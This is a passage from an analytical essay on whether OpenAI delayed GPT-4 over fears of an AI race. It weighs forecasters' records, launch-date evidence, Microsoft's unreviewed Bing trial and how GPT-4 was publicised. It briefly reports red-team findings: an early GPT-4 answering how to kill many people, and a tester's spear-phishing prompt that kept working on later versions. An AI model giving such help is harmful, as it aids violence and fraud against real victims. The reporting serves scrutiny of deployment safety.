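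Randomised trials are an exception, because both conditions happen, but to different people. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use large language models. After eight weeks, 6.6% of the first group and 5.2% of the second had completed the three most important tasks, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

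The 30 participants with the best forecasting records gave median predictions of an 8% success rate without language models and 16% with them. The first prediction was almost exactly right, but the trial found no benefit from the models. If the trial had included only people without language models, nobody would have discovered that these forecasters were wrong about the effect. Similarly, an accurate prediction of what followed GPT-4's launch in March could leave a mistake about a September launch undetected.

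OpenAI could not run such a trial on the AI industry. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is trying a substitute by testing AI forecasting systems on the strategy game *Freeciv*, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ. The institute had earlier found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Something similar might be true of people, and if so, a forecaster's record on ordinary questions would overstate how well they could answer OpenAI's.

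### Expertise as a track record

OpenAI's idea of an expert comes from *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, which the system card cites. In the 1980s, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and he began to wonder what the word "expert" meant. So he asked people for predictions with clear deadlines and kept score.

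The book describes how some volunteers, many with no special knowledge of the subjects, did much better than others in a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Tetlock and Gardner call the best of them superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of that tournament, or who later did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. OpenAI's wording was looser and did not mention a cut-off. Its forecasters may have met this definition, but the card does not establish that they did.

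There are good reasons for this approach. People who know an industry well often have a stake in it, or a reputation for a particular view, and they seldom find out how accurate their predictions are. Collective forecasts also have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

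OpenAI's question was also fairly close to ordinary tournament questions. It probably concerned a period of months or a couple of years, which is about the longest period that most tournament questions cover. Tournaments now regularly include questions about the behaviour of AI companies. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the example of whether OpenAI would file the first papers for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. A question about whether a competitor would release a model by a given date is fairly similar, provided it has no condition attached.

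A good forecasting record can't make up for missing information. A rival's release date depends on how far along its unreleased models are, what its executives are afraid of and how much money they can get. OpenAI could have told the forecasters about GPT-4, but little about what was going on inside Google. Someone who had recently worked there might have known more, even with a poor record of forecasting elections and wars.

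Studies comparing forecasters with subject specialists do not clearly favour either. In the trial with language models, participants with forecasting records came closest to the result and virologists did worst, although Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one result. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate across all the questions with known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individuals in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. It would have been informative if OpenAI had also asked specialists its questions and reported whether they agreed with the forecasters.

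Oddly, OpenAI's definition of expertise as a measured record in competitive forecasting would now include some AI systems. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on a standard set of questions. Under this definition, OpenAI could get expert advice on when to release its next model from one of its existing models.

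### How skilled forecasters have done on AI

Forecasters with excellent records in other fields have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. An early test was a contest that machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021 with superforecasters on the Hypermind platform. They predicted the best score that any AI model would achieve by June 2022 on each of two benchmarks (sets of test questions).

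Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, gives the results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the forecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high school students, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the actual score was 50%.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did, so knowing the field did not prevent the error. He learned from the mistake, and when he predicted two benchmark scores in mid-2022 for the following summer, both results fell comfortably within the range he had thought likely. If OpenAI recruited its forecasters after GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, it could already have known that the first round of forecasts had gone badly.

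The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. They forecast threats to humanity and nearer-term events, and tried to change one another's minds. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute assessed the results, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

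| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50, and they expected machines to remove over thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Specialists overestimated progress on both by even more. The superforecasters therefore seem to have underrated AI in particular, which is awkward for OpenAI because it chose its forecasters by their records on other subjects.

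More recently, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern when he compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd includes his own mistakes. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

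Many of the misses have a common cause, which makes the list less damning than it looks. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and that his forecasts often assumed something in between. Anyone who guessed wrong about that would have forecast too low on nearly every benchmark, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen separate ones. But skilled forecasters had made much the same mistake in 2021 and 2022, and were still making it in the summer of 2026. According to Alexander, top forecasters that summer gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September.

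Superforecasters have begun to adjust their AI timelines. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030, so superforecasters now expected faster progress than experts did. Both groups probably still underestimated the pace. They expected AI to handle tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached three hours and six minutes in May, before the survey had closed.

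Medians can also hide a lot of disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* found low median forecasts for one programming benchmark, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. OpenAI's one-sentence result is likewise consistent with either a unanimous panel or a narrow majority.

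### From benchmark scores to the behaviour of companies

All this matters because OpenAI's question was partly about AI's abilities. But a company's decision to rush out a product depends on money, fear and pride as much as technology, and superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting what governments and other institutions would do. They have also done reasonably well at predicting some of AI's social effects. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

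Still, a rival can't release a model comparable to GPT-4 until it can build one, so a forecaster who underestimates how fast the technology is moving will probably also expect rivals to catch up later than they do.

There is also some direct evidence about companies' decisions. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and specialists predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence thought this was a massive underestimate and expected a run to cost over $1 billion by 2025. How much to spend on training is a business decision that depends partly on what competitors are spending. The forecasters therefore seem to have underrated companies' willingness to spend more, which is what drives a race. They were closer on revenue: superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a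 year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's account the companies passed a rate of $100 billion in July.

Such errors do not show whether OpenAI's forecasters overrated or underrated the benefit of a delay, because that depends on the difference between two probabilities. In the invented example, if the forecasters were 15 points too low about both launch dates, the right numbers would be 85% for March and 70% for September, and the effect of waiting would still be 15 points. If the rival was much further along than they realised, the right numbers might be 95% and 93%, and waiting would achieve almost nothing. If they underestimated how much money a spectacular launch would bring into the industry, the right numbers might be 90% and 55%, and waiting would be more than twice as useful as they thought.

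Specialists in AI forecasting might not have done better. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people known for predicting AI well earned that reputation mostly on technical progress, and have a worse record on politics and culture. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the four employees OpenAI credited with the acceleration forecasting. In 2021 he correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, neither of which happened as he expected. In *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but in reality China's leading developers still compete with one another.

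Predicting how Google or a Chinese company would respond to GPT-4 required both kinds of skill. OpenAI had Kokotajlo on staff and people with tournament records making the forecasts, a sensible combination in theory.

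## Whether OpenAI delayed GPT-4, and the case for and against waiting

Some people regard the seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its launch as a voluntary slowdown, while others think OpenAI needed the time to turn the model into a product. They disagree partly about facts, such as OpenAI's planned launch date, and partly about what counts as a delay.

### What six more months would have meant

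Counted from the actual launch, the "further six months" that OpenAI's forecasters considered would have ended in mid-September 2023.

But the forecasters made their predictions before the launch, presumably based on the date OpenAI then expected. If that date was earlier than 14 March, OpenAI had already waited part of the six months by the time it launched. The table shows how much for three example dates.

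| Launch date the forecasters assumed | Six months later | Part of the delay already over by 14 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2022 | Mid-May 2023 | About four months |
| Mid-January 2023 | Mid-July 2023 | About two months |
| Mid-March 2023 | Mid-September 2023 | None |

The wording fits the last row best, but OpenAI has not disclosed when it asked the forecasters, so any of the three could be right. If the first row is right, OpenAI would have delayed for most of the time the forecasters considered, whether or not because of them.

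There are three ways to test whether OpenAI acted on the prediction. One is whether the launch came later than planned. Another is whether it came later than it would have without the forecasts, whatever the plan was. The third is whether OpenAI waited partly because it feared a race, even if the forecasts had no effect.

### The planned launch date

The best public evidence of OpenAI's release plan is in Roose (2023), *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a New York Times column that the Khaleej Times reprinted. Three people with knowledge of OpenAI's workings told Roose that, as of mid-November 2022, the company planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. GPT-4 launched on 14 March 2023, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have postponed it after November, unless "early 2023" meant January.

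The November plan might already have included a delay. Roose's sources could have described it in the same words if OpenAI had originally meant to launch in October and the forecasters had persuaded it to wait until the new year. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester, got access to GPT-4 in August 2022. He recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the company told testers only two things about its launch plans, that the release wouldn't be right away and that this was not the final version. So OpenAI intended some wait from the start, but there is no public record of an earlier target date.

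Competition led OpenAI to move faster that autumn. According to Roose's column, some executives worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. In mid-November they told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model within two weeks. They also thought feedback from its users would help improve GPT-4. ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. OpenAI kept to its schedule for GPT-4 but rushed out a weaker product for fear of being overtaken, which is close to its own definition of racing dynamics.

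### Whether the forecasts changed the date

Showing that the forecasts delayed GPT-4 would require a schedule from before the exercise or an account from someone involved in the decision, and neither is public. The indirect evidence is about whether GPT-4 could have launched sooner, because if it wasn't ready, the forecasts can't have delayed it.

Labenz's account suggests that GPT-4 was far from ready in the early autumn of 2022. He tested the model for two months, at what he describes as 80 hours a week. The first version attempted any request, however harmful. OpenAI later gave the testers a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but it still answered when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible. At the end of the project, he told OpenAI that he supported launching GPT-4 because the good would outweigh the bad, but that the company did not have the model anywhere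 close to under control.

Roose's sources gave a later and more favourable account, saying that GPT-4 was "nearly ready" by mid-November after months of testing and fine-tuning. OpenAI may have used the four months before the March launch to apply what it learned from ChatGPT. It may also have lacked the computing power to serve a larger model to the public, since ChatGPT was already going down often when it ran out of processing capacity. Either reason could have led to a March launch without any forecasts.

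The same uncertainty affects the claim that OpenAI deliberately slowed down. The claim came up after the launch, in a discussion of a bet about AI progress that would have been void if a major laboratory had deliberately slowed down. Someone asked whether GPT-4 counted as a slowdown, since OpenAI had had the model since August and had spent the time evaluating it. Someone replied that the case was confusing, because OpenAI seemed to have built the model very fast and then taken some months to study and adjust it.

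A sensible test would be to compare OpenAI with a developer that had the same model but no concern about safety or racing. That developer would still have needed to make GPT-4 follow instructions, build a product around it and find enough chips to run it. If this would have taken five months, OpenAI slowed down by about two; if it would have taken seven, OpenAI did not slow down at all, even if its staff worked on safety throughout. The public evidence is consistent with both.

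### Racing as a reason for the wait

OpenAI said in the system card that acceleration risk was one of its reasons for waiting. That statement is the only direct evidence that fear of a race influenced the decision.

Elsewhere, OpenAI's staff described the same period in terms of work on the model. Fortune named Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's alignment team, as one of those explaining the work, which it summed up as six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that OpenAI had spent "more than 6 months evaluating, testing, and improving the system". His description of those months covers outside testers, training data and refusals of harmful requests, but not rivals.

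These accounts don't contradict the system card, since OpenAI could have had several reasons for the same work. Senators were also more likely to ask about harmful output than about how a launch might affect Google's schedule. But if OpenAI needed seven months to make GPT-4 safe enough to sell, its worry about a race, even if sincere, didn't lengthen the wait.

A release condition written down in advance, such as a rule against launching until some measure of racing had fallen, would be better evidence. Labenz asked OpenAI whether it had set any preconditions for releasing the model, and was told it couldn't say anything about that. The company may have had such conditions and kept them from an outside tester, but it has not published any since.

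### GPT-4 in Bing before the launch

GPT-4's deployment may have begun before 14 March. That day, OpenAI's partner Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing preview had been using an early version of the model for five weeks (GeekWire, *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4*). If deployment means making a trained model available to users through a product, Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in early February, and another six months of delay would have ended in August.

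Fortune (2023) called Bing one of the first, and certainly the highest-profile, introductions to generative AI for many consumers. Until the March launch, though, people could only guess which model Bing used, OpenAI had not published GPT-4's test results, and outside programmers could not build products with GPT-4. The launch changed all of this and also made GPT-4 available through ChatGPT's paid subscription.

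The value of delaying GPT-4 depends on what provoked rivals. If seeing a capable chatbot in use was enough, OpenAI would have achieved little by postponing its own launch while Bing stayed online. If rivals responded mainly to published scores, or to losing programmers as customers, postponing the March launch would have achieved more.

Microsoft had also tested the model on the public in 2022. In an article about OpenAI whistleblowers, Roose (2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's allegation that Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. But Microsoft had earlier told Semafor, for *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, that its chat tests in India began in late 2020 with "earlier models". In the first version of Roose's article, which the NZ Herald carried, Microsoft denied that the tests used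 any OpenAI model. After publication, Microsoft said Bing had in fact run a small "flight", a trial on some of its users, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board to review new models for major risks before public release. Microsoft admitted that the board had not reviewed the Indian trial beforehand, though it said the trial received approval later. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the trial from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

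Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which draws on a later New Yorker investigation, adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the trial. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the trial informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, describes another lapse from about the same time. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that three enhancements to GPT-4 had safety approval when only one did.

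The Indian trial was small, and it is unlikely to have affected any rival, since Microsoft did not admit to it until 2024. It matters more as evidence about who controlled GPT-4's release. To hold the model back for six more months, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft to wait too. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into Bing's chatbot too early, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. A forecaster asked about a delay would have needed to know whether it covered Bing. If it did, the delay depended on both companies holding back, and OpenAI could not promise that Microsoft would.

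### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, did delay a model because of concerns about racing. By its own account, it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and other available systems had narrowed.

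CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used Anthropic's decision to wait as an example in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report on costly signals. These are statements or actions that the sender can't go back on without losing something. A company that gives up customers to avoid racing is more believable than one that only says it dislikes racing. CSET classed Anthropic's wait as an "installment cost", which the sender bears over time and can't recover. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board when it came out.

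Anthropic probably lost a lot by waiting. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months after its debut, according to Roose's 2023 column, and OpenAI had agreed a $10 billion deal with Microsoft, while Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. The delay cannot explain the whole gap, because OpenAI was already the larger company and Microsoft had backed it since 2019. But Anthropic did give up its chance to release the first widely talked-about chatbot.

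The benefit to the world is much harder to determine. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the rush into chatbots by a few months, but OpenAI's executives still feared that rivals would release one first. Restraint is less likely to reassure a competitor who can't see it or doesn't expect it to last. Fudenberg and Koh identified this problem with systems that stay hidden until release.

Anthropic's restraint also had limits. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* contrasts the position that Anthropic would not advance state-of-the-art capabilities with its announcement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". ControlAI campaigns against the AI companies and chose its examples accordingly, but the contrast is fair. A company that loses customers by holding back has a growing incentive to stop doing so.

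Anthropic's rule also could not have worked for OpenAI. Anthropic waited until another company had released something similar, which only a company willing to come second can do. If every developer followed the rule, none would launch. As the leader, OpenAI would have had to wait until a fixed date or until it met a condition, such as finishing certain safety research.

### Learning from use

OpenAI's main argument for releasing models early is that it learns from how people use them. In his Senate testimony, Altman wrote that the company cannot anticipate every beneficial use, abuse or failure of its technology, so real use is vital for making it safer. He added that people and institutions need time to adjust to increasingly capable AI. On this view, a developer that keeps a model in the laboratory for six months learns little about it and does nothing to help the public adjust.

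Altman defended the release of ChatGPT the same way. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a 2023 profile in The Atlantic, reports that he had no regrets about it and considered it a public service. He argued that OpenAI could have kept building in private for years, but that the public would then have had no chance to prepare for the result.

OpenAI applied this argument to GPT-4, writing in the system card that the launch balanced minimising risk, "enabling positive use cases, and learning from deployment". This is the closest the card comes to explaining why OpenAI launched in March.

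The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a company serious about gradual release would release one AI, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to release GPT-4 next. If learning takes time, the argument for iterative deployment is also an argument for longer gaps between releases. Alexander's standard is too strict as stated, because researchers never learn everything they can from a model, but releasing GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT was early by almost any standard.

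OpenAI could also have kept learning without a full launch. In his testimony, Altman described releasing models to "gradually larger groups of people", and a developer can spend another six months at an intermediate stage. It is less clear how much OpenAI would have learned that way. By Labenz's account, the group of outside testers he joined had only about 30 members, of whom half were engaged and most had little skill in writing prompts. Millions of users will find things that such a group misses. But OpenAI could have recruited more and better testers at little cost, so the group's limits are also an argument for better private testing.

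Microsoft argued for public testing more bluntly. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," its vice-president Yusuf Mehdi said in February 2023. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes his remark. The center would prefer companies to keep new systems in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any release, since nobody knows how to test a language model fully.

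Learning from use makes a model safer only if the developer acts on what it learns. During the 2022 tests, Labenz wrote a prompt that got GPT-4 to carry out spear-phishing, a fraud that tricks a chosen victim with personalised messages. He reports that the prompt worked on every later version until GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. OpenAI knew about the problem before the launch, and Labenz thought the company could have fixed it at modest cost but did not make it a priority.

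### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential that could make later progress more sudden. Suppose the supply of AI chips doubles every year and developers train a new model each year with all the chips they can get, so each model uses twice as much computing power as the last. If every developer stopped training for three years while the chip factories kept running, the next model could use eight times as much computing power as the last one. Society would then have to adjust to the change all at once instead of in three yearly steps.

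In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI used this idea to argue for reaching artificial general intelligence sooner. Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Takeoff is the period in which the first such system leads to much more powerful ones. If the first one arrives while chips are still scarce, its successors will have less spare computing power, so the takeoff is likely to be slower. That would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment. Altman also thought short timelines might help developers coordinate.

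This is hard to reconcile with the system card, published less than three weeks later, where OpenAI listed shorter timelines among the dangers of acceleration. The company did not explain the discrepancy, but perhaps it thought that short timelines were good if they came from steady progress and bad if they came from a race.

The computing overhang argument is a weak one against delaying GPT-4. OpenAI had finished the main training run by August 2022, so it had already used the computing power, and it could have trained its next model on the same chips while it waited to launch. That would have widened the gap between the models OpenAI had and the ones the public knew about, but this is a separate problem that the learning argument covers better. A delay would have added to a computing overhang only if it had slowed later training runs more than chip production.

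Launches also affect chip production, because a spectacular release brings in money and developers spend much of it on chips. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, by Garrison Lovely, makes a related objection. Altman had been trying to raise enormous sums to expand chip manufacturing, and more chips would mean a larger overhang, which moving quickly was supposed to prevent. Lovely also found the claim about coordination "far from obvious". OpenAI made the overhang argument about artificial general intelligence and does not appear to have used it to explain the date of GPT-4's launch.

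### Rivals launching anyway

If other companies were going to release comparable models by the autumn regardless, waiting would have lost OpenAI its lead without making anyone safer. There is some evidence that rivals were already releasing models. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023) lists other releases and announcements from the week of GPT-4's launch. Google offered programmers access to its PaLM language model and presented a new medical model, Anthropic released Claude by invitation, and Tsinghua University in China launched a chatbot in Chinese and English.

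These developers must have prepared their releases before they saw GPT-4's launch, so most would probably have come out that week even if OpenAI had waited until September. This shows that rivals were active, but not that any of them was close to releasing a model as capable as GPT-4, or that their work over the next year would have gone as fast without it. ChatGPT may also have sped up some of these releases. Roose reported that Google had declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT and was fast-tracking many AI products.

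The forecasters had in effect already considered the objection that rivals would behave the same whatever OpenAI did. If they had been sure of this, they would have had little reason to predict that a delay would reduce acceleration. They may have been wrong, or may have expected only a small reduction, but anyone who raises the objection is disagreeing with them.

The claim that rivals will launch anyway can also be self-fulfilling. OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because it feared other companies' chatbots. Anthropic was holding Claude back until someone else released a similar product, so OpenAI's launch removed Anthropic's reason for waiting. Each company could then cite the other as proof that holding back was pointless.

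Alexander also discusses a more ambitious version of the argument, that careful developers should stay ahead of careless ones. A lead does let a developer take more care, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues shows. But it adds safety only when the developer uses it to take precautions, and a six-month wait would have been one way to do that. OpenAI did not publicly argue that rivals left it no choice about GPT-4. The closest claim on record is what Roose's sources said about ChatGPT.

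### Shrinking returns to further delay

OpenAI had already waited for months. A plausible guess is that the company thought another six would add little, but it has not said so.

The guess is reasonable for faults in the model. If every two months of testing uncovered half of the remaining faults, the first six months would uncover 87.5% of the original total, and the next six only about 11%. Real testing is less regular, but testers tend to find the obvious problems first. Labenz's spear-phishing prompt suggests another limit, because more testing time doesn't help with a fault that the developer has already found and left unfixed.

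The effect on a race need not shrink in the same way. If rivals start to respond only when they see GPT-4, each month of waiting delays their response by about a month, so the twelfth month helps as much as the first. Later months could even help more if they allow time for a major change, such as an agreement between developers or a new law. But further waiting could suddenly stop helping if a rival released an equally good model in the meantime.

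OpenAI's safety work and its concern about acceleration need separate calculations. OpenAI could have been right that further testing was no longer worth the wait, while the forecasters were also right that waiting would still slow the race. To find out whether that benefit was shrinking, OpenAI would have needed forecasts for several lengths of delay, such as one, three, six and twelve months. It published a result only for six months.

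## Whether a quieter launch was possible, and how GPT-4 was announced

The other measure OpenAI named, a quieter communications strategy, would have been a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than waiting another six months. It could have released GPT-4 on the same day, to the same customers and at the same price, with less publicity. But OpenAI doubted how much this would achieve, because people can easily try a model's new abilities for themselves.

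### What counts as quiet

OpenAI did not define a quiet communications strategy. Publicity for a launch includes at least advance promotion, demonstrations, access for journalists, claims about performance, and technical disclosure. A company can limit some of these without limiting the others.

Publicity and technical disclosure also reach different people. An exam score or a live demonstration can impress customers and investors who would never read a research paper, and a rival's executives may then feel that they have to respond quickly. Technical detail mostly interests the rival's engineers, who can use it to build something similar.

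How much a company publicizes a model is separate from how many people can use it. OpenAI said little about ChatGPT when it opened it to everyone, but advertised GPT-4's ability to read images when hardly anyone could use it yet.

### GPT-3 in 2020

The system card uses "the GPT-3 deployment" as its point of comparison. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3 in May 2020, and OpenAI opened the model to outside programmers on 11 June. "Deployment" most naturally means the June release, though many people probably learned about the model from the paper.

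OpenAI hardly promoted GPT-3 in June 2020. Its announcement, *OpenAI API* (OpenAI, 2020), presented a general service for programmers and mentioned GPT-3 only briefly, as the family of models behind it. The company named a few early users, including Quizlet and Reddit, and invited others to request access to a private beta. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists several more companies that had tried the service before the launch.

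The GPT-3 paper made bolder claims. Brown and colleagues reported that the model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and that people had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones. They also listed tasks it did badly and marked scores that might be too high because test questions were in the training data. They disclosed much about how they built the model, including its number of layers, its training data and the computing power it took.

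Most of the hype around GPT-3 came from users. Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020) describes what testers had made by July, including a search engine and an app, built by one developer in three hours, for talking to historical figures. An engineer was keeping a list of the most striking examples, according to Synced (2020), while the psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, had repeatedly asked for access and not received it. MIT Technology Review headlined an article *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. Altman tweeted that the hype was "way too much". By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the service (OpenAI, 2020).

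GPT-3's launch therefore attracted a lot of attention, although OpenAI did little to publicize it. This makes the forecasters' prediction harder to interpret, because it is unclear from the card whether they were comparing OpenAI's own conduct or the total attention a launch received. In the first case, a quieter strategy than in 2020 would have meant little more than a short notice to programmers. In the second, OpenAI would have had to influence what its early users posted.

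### GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI did little to promote GPT-4 in advance. Kahn (2023) writes in Fortune that people who followed AI had known for at least a year that the model was coming. After ChatGPT's success, Altman called the rumours about GPT-4 "a ridiculous thing" and said people were "begging to be disappointed". Microsoft's German branch, however, said that GPT-4 would arrive the following week and would handle more than text, according to a March 2023 news report listed in the *'GPT-4' directory*, an online bibliography.

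On launch day, OpenAI used most of the usual ways to attract attention. The launch post credited GPT-4 with "human-level performance" on various professional and academic tests, and led with the bar exam. The product page compared the model with ChatGPT, which millions of people had already used. Along with bar exam results, it reported that ChatGPT reached the 31st percentile in a biology olympiad and GPT-4 the 99th.

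OpenAI chose flattering examples when it announced GPT-4. The full results in Achiam and colleagues' report include a competitive programming rating below the 5th percentile and an English language exam on which GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also gave a live demonstration online. In *GPT-4 Developer Livestream*, Willison (2023) reported that it lasted 25 minutes and was most struck when Brockman pasted in part of the tax code and had GPT-4 work through a tax question step by step. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 is a safer and more useful ChatGPT that understands images* (2023) highlights how the model turned a handwritten note into the code for a working website. The event was mainly for developers, but *OpenAI's GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things* (Capelouto, 2023) notes that it also showed abilities ordinary users could use.

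Journalists got access too. Kahn interviewed several of the model's builders on launch day and saw a demonstration in which GPT-4 summarised an article using only words that began with G. OpenAI also named companies already using its technology, including Dropbox and Intercom on the product page and Stripe in the launch post. Be My Eyes, an app for people with impaired sight, was the first to get the image feature.

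OpenAI was open about GPT-4's faults, which made the publicity more honest but hardly quieter. It wrote in the launch post that the model still made things up, and that in casual conversation the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle". Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said to Kahn, "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?"

The table compares the two launches.

| Part of the publicity | GPT-3 in 2020 | GPT-4 in 2023 | Quieter in 2023? |
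|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion beforehand | A research paper the month before | Altman played down rumours, but Microsoft's German branch revealed the launch | About the same |
| Demonstrations | Mostly by outside testers | A livestream by OpenAI's president | No |
| Access for journalists | Little on record | Interviews and a private demonstration | Probably not |
| Claims about performance | Research benchmarks, in a paper | Exam results, on the product page and in the launch post | No |
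| Technical detail | Size, design, training data and computing power | Almost none | Yes |

Overall, OpenAI announced GPT-4 more loudly than GPT-3, except in technical detail, which matters least to the general public. Circumstances explain part of the difference, since any major OpenAI release after ChatGPT would have made headlines. But OpenAI could have published all the same safety information without holding a livestream or putting exam percentiles on a product page.

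### Secrecy about how the model works

A company can withhold how it built a model and still publicize what the model can do. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding GPT-4's size, training data and computing power, but Sutskever told Kahn that the reason was mainly competition, because OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, when models could do more harm.

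Critics thought this did not fit the company's name. Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at Nomic AI, complained that the 98-page report disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), part of an index that scores AI developers on transparency, still gave GPT-4 no points for disclosing the size or sources of its data, the computing power used or the amount of hardware. It did credit OpenAI for describing the stages of training.

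Secrecy may have slowed rivals down whatever OpenAI's motive was, because a company that doesn't know how GPT-4 was built has to spend time and money working it out. But it did not make rivals less eager to try. OpenAI may even have encouraged them by publishing its accurate prediction of GPT-4's loss, which it made from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. An investor could reasonably take this as evidence that a bigger training run is a fairly safe investment.

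If other companies copied OpenAI's secrecy, it would have spread a bad norm, increasing one part of acceleration risk while reducing another. The card does not discuss this. The forecasters' prediction was about communications, so it may not have covered technical disclosure.

### ChatGPT's low-key release

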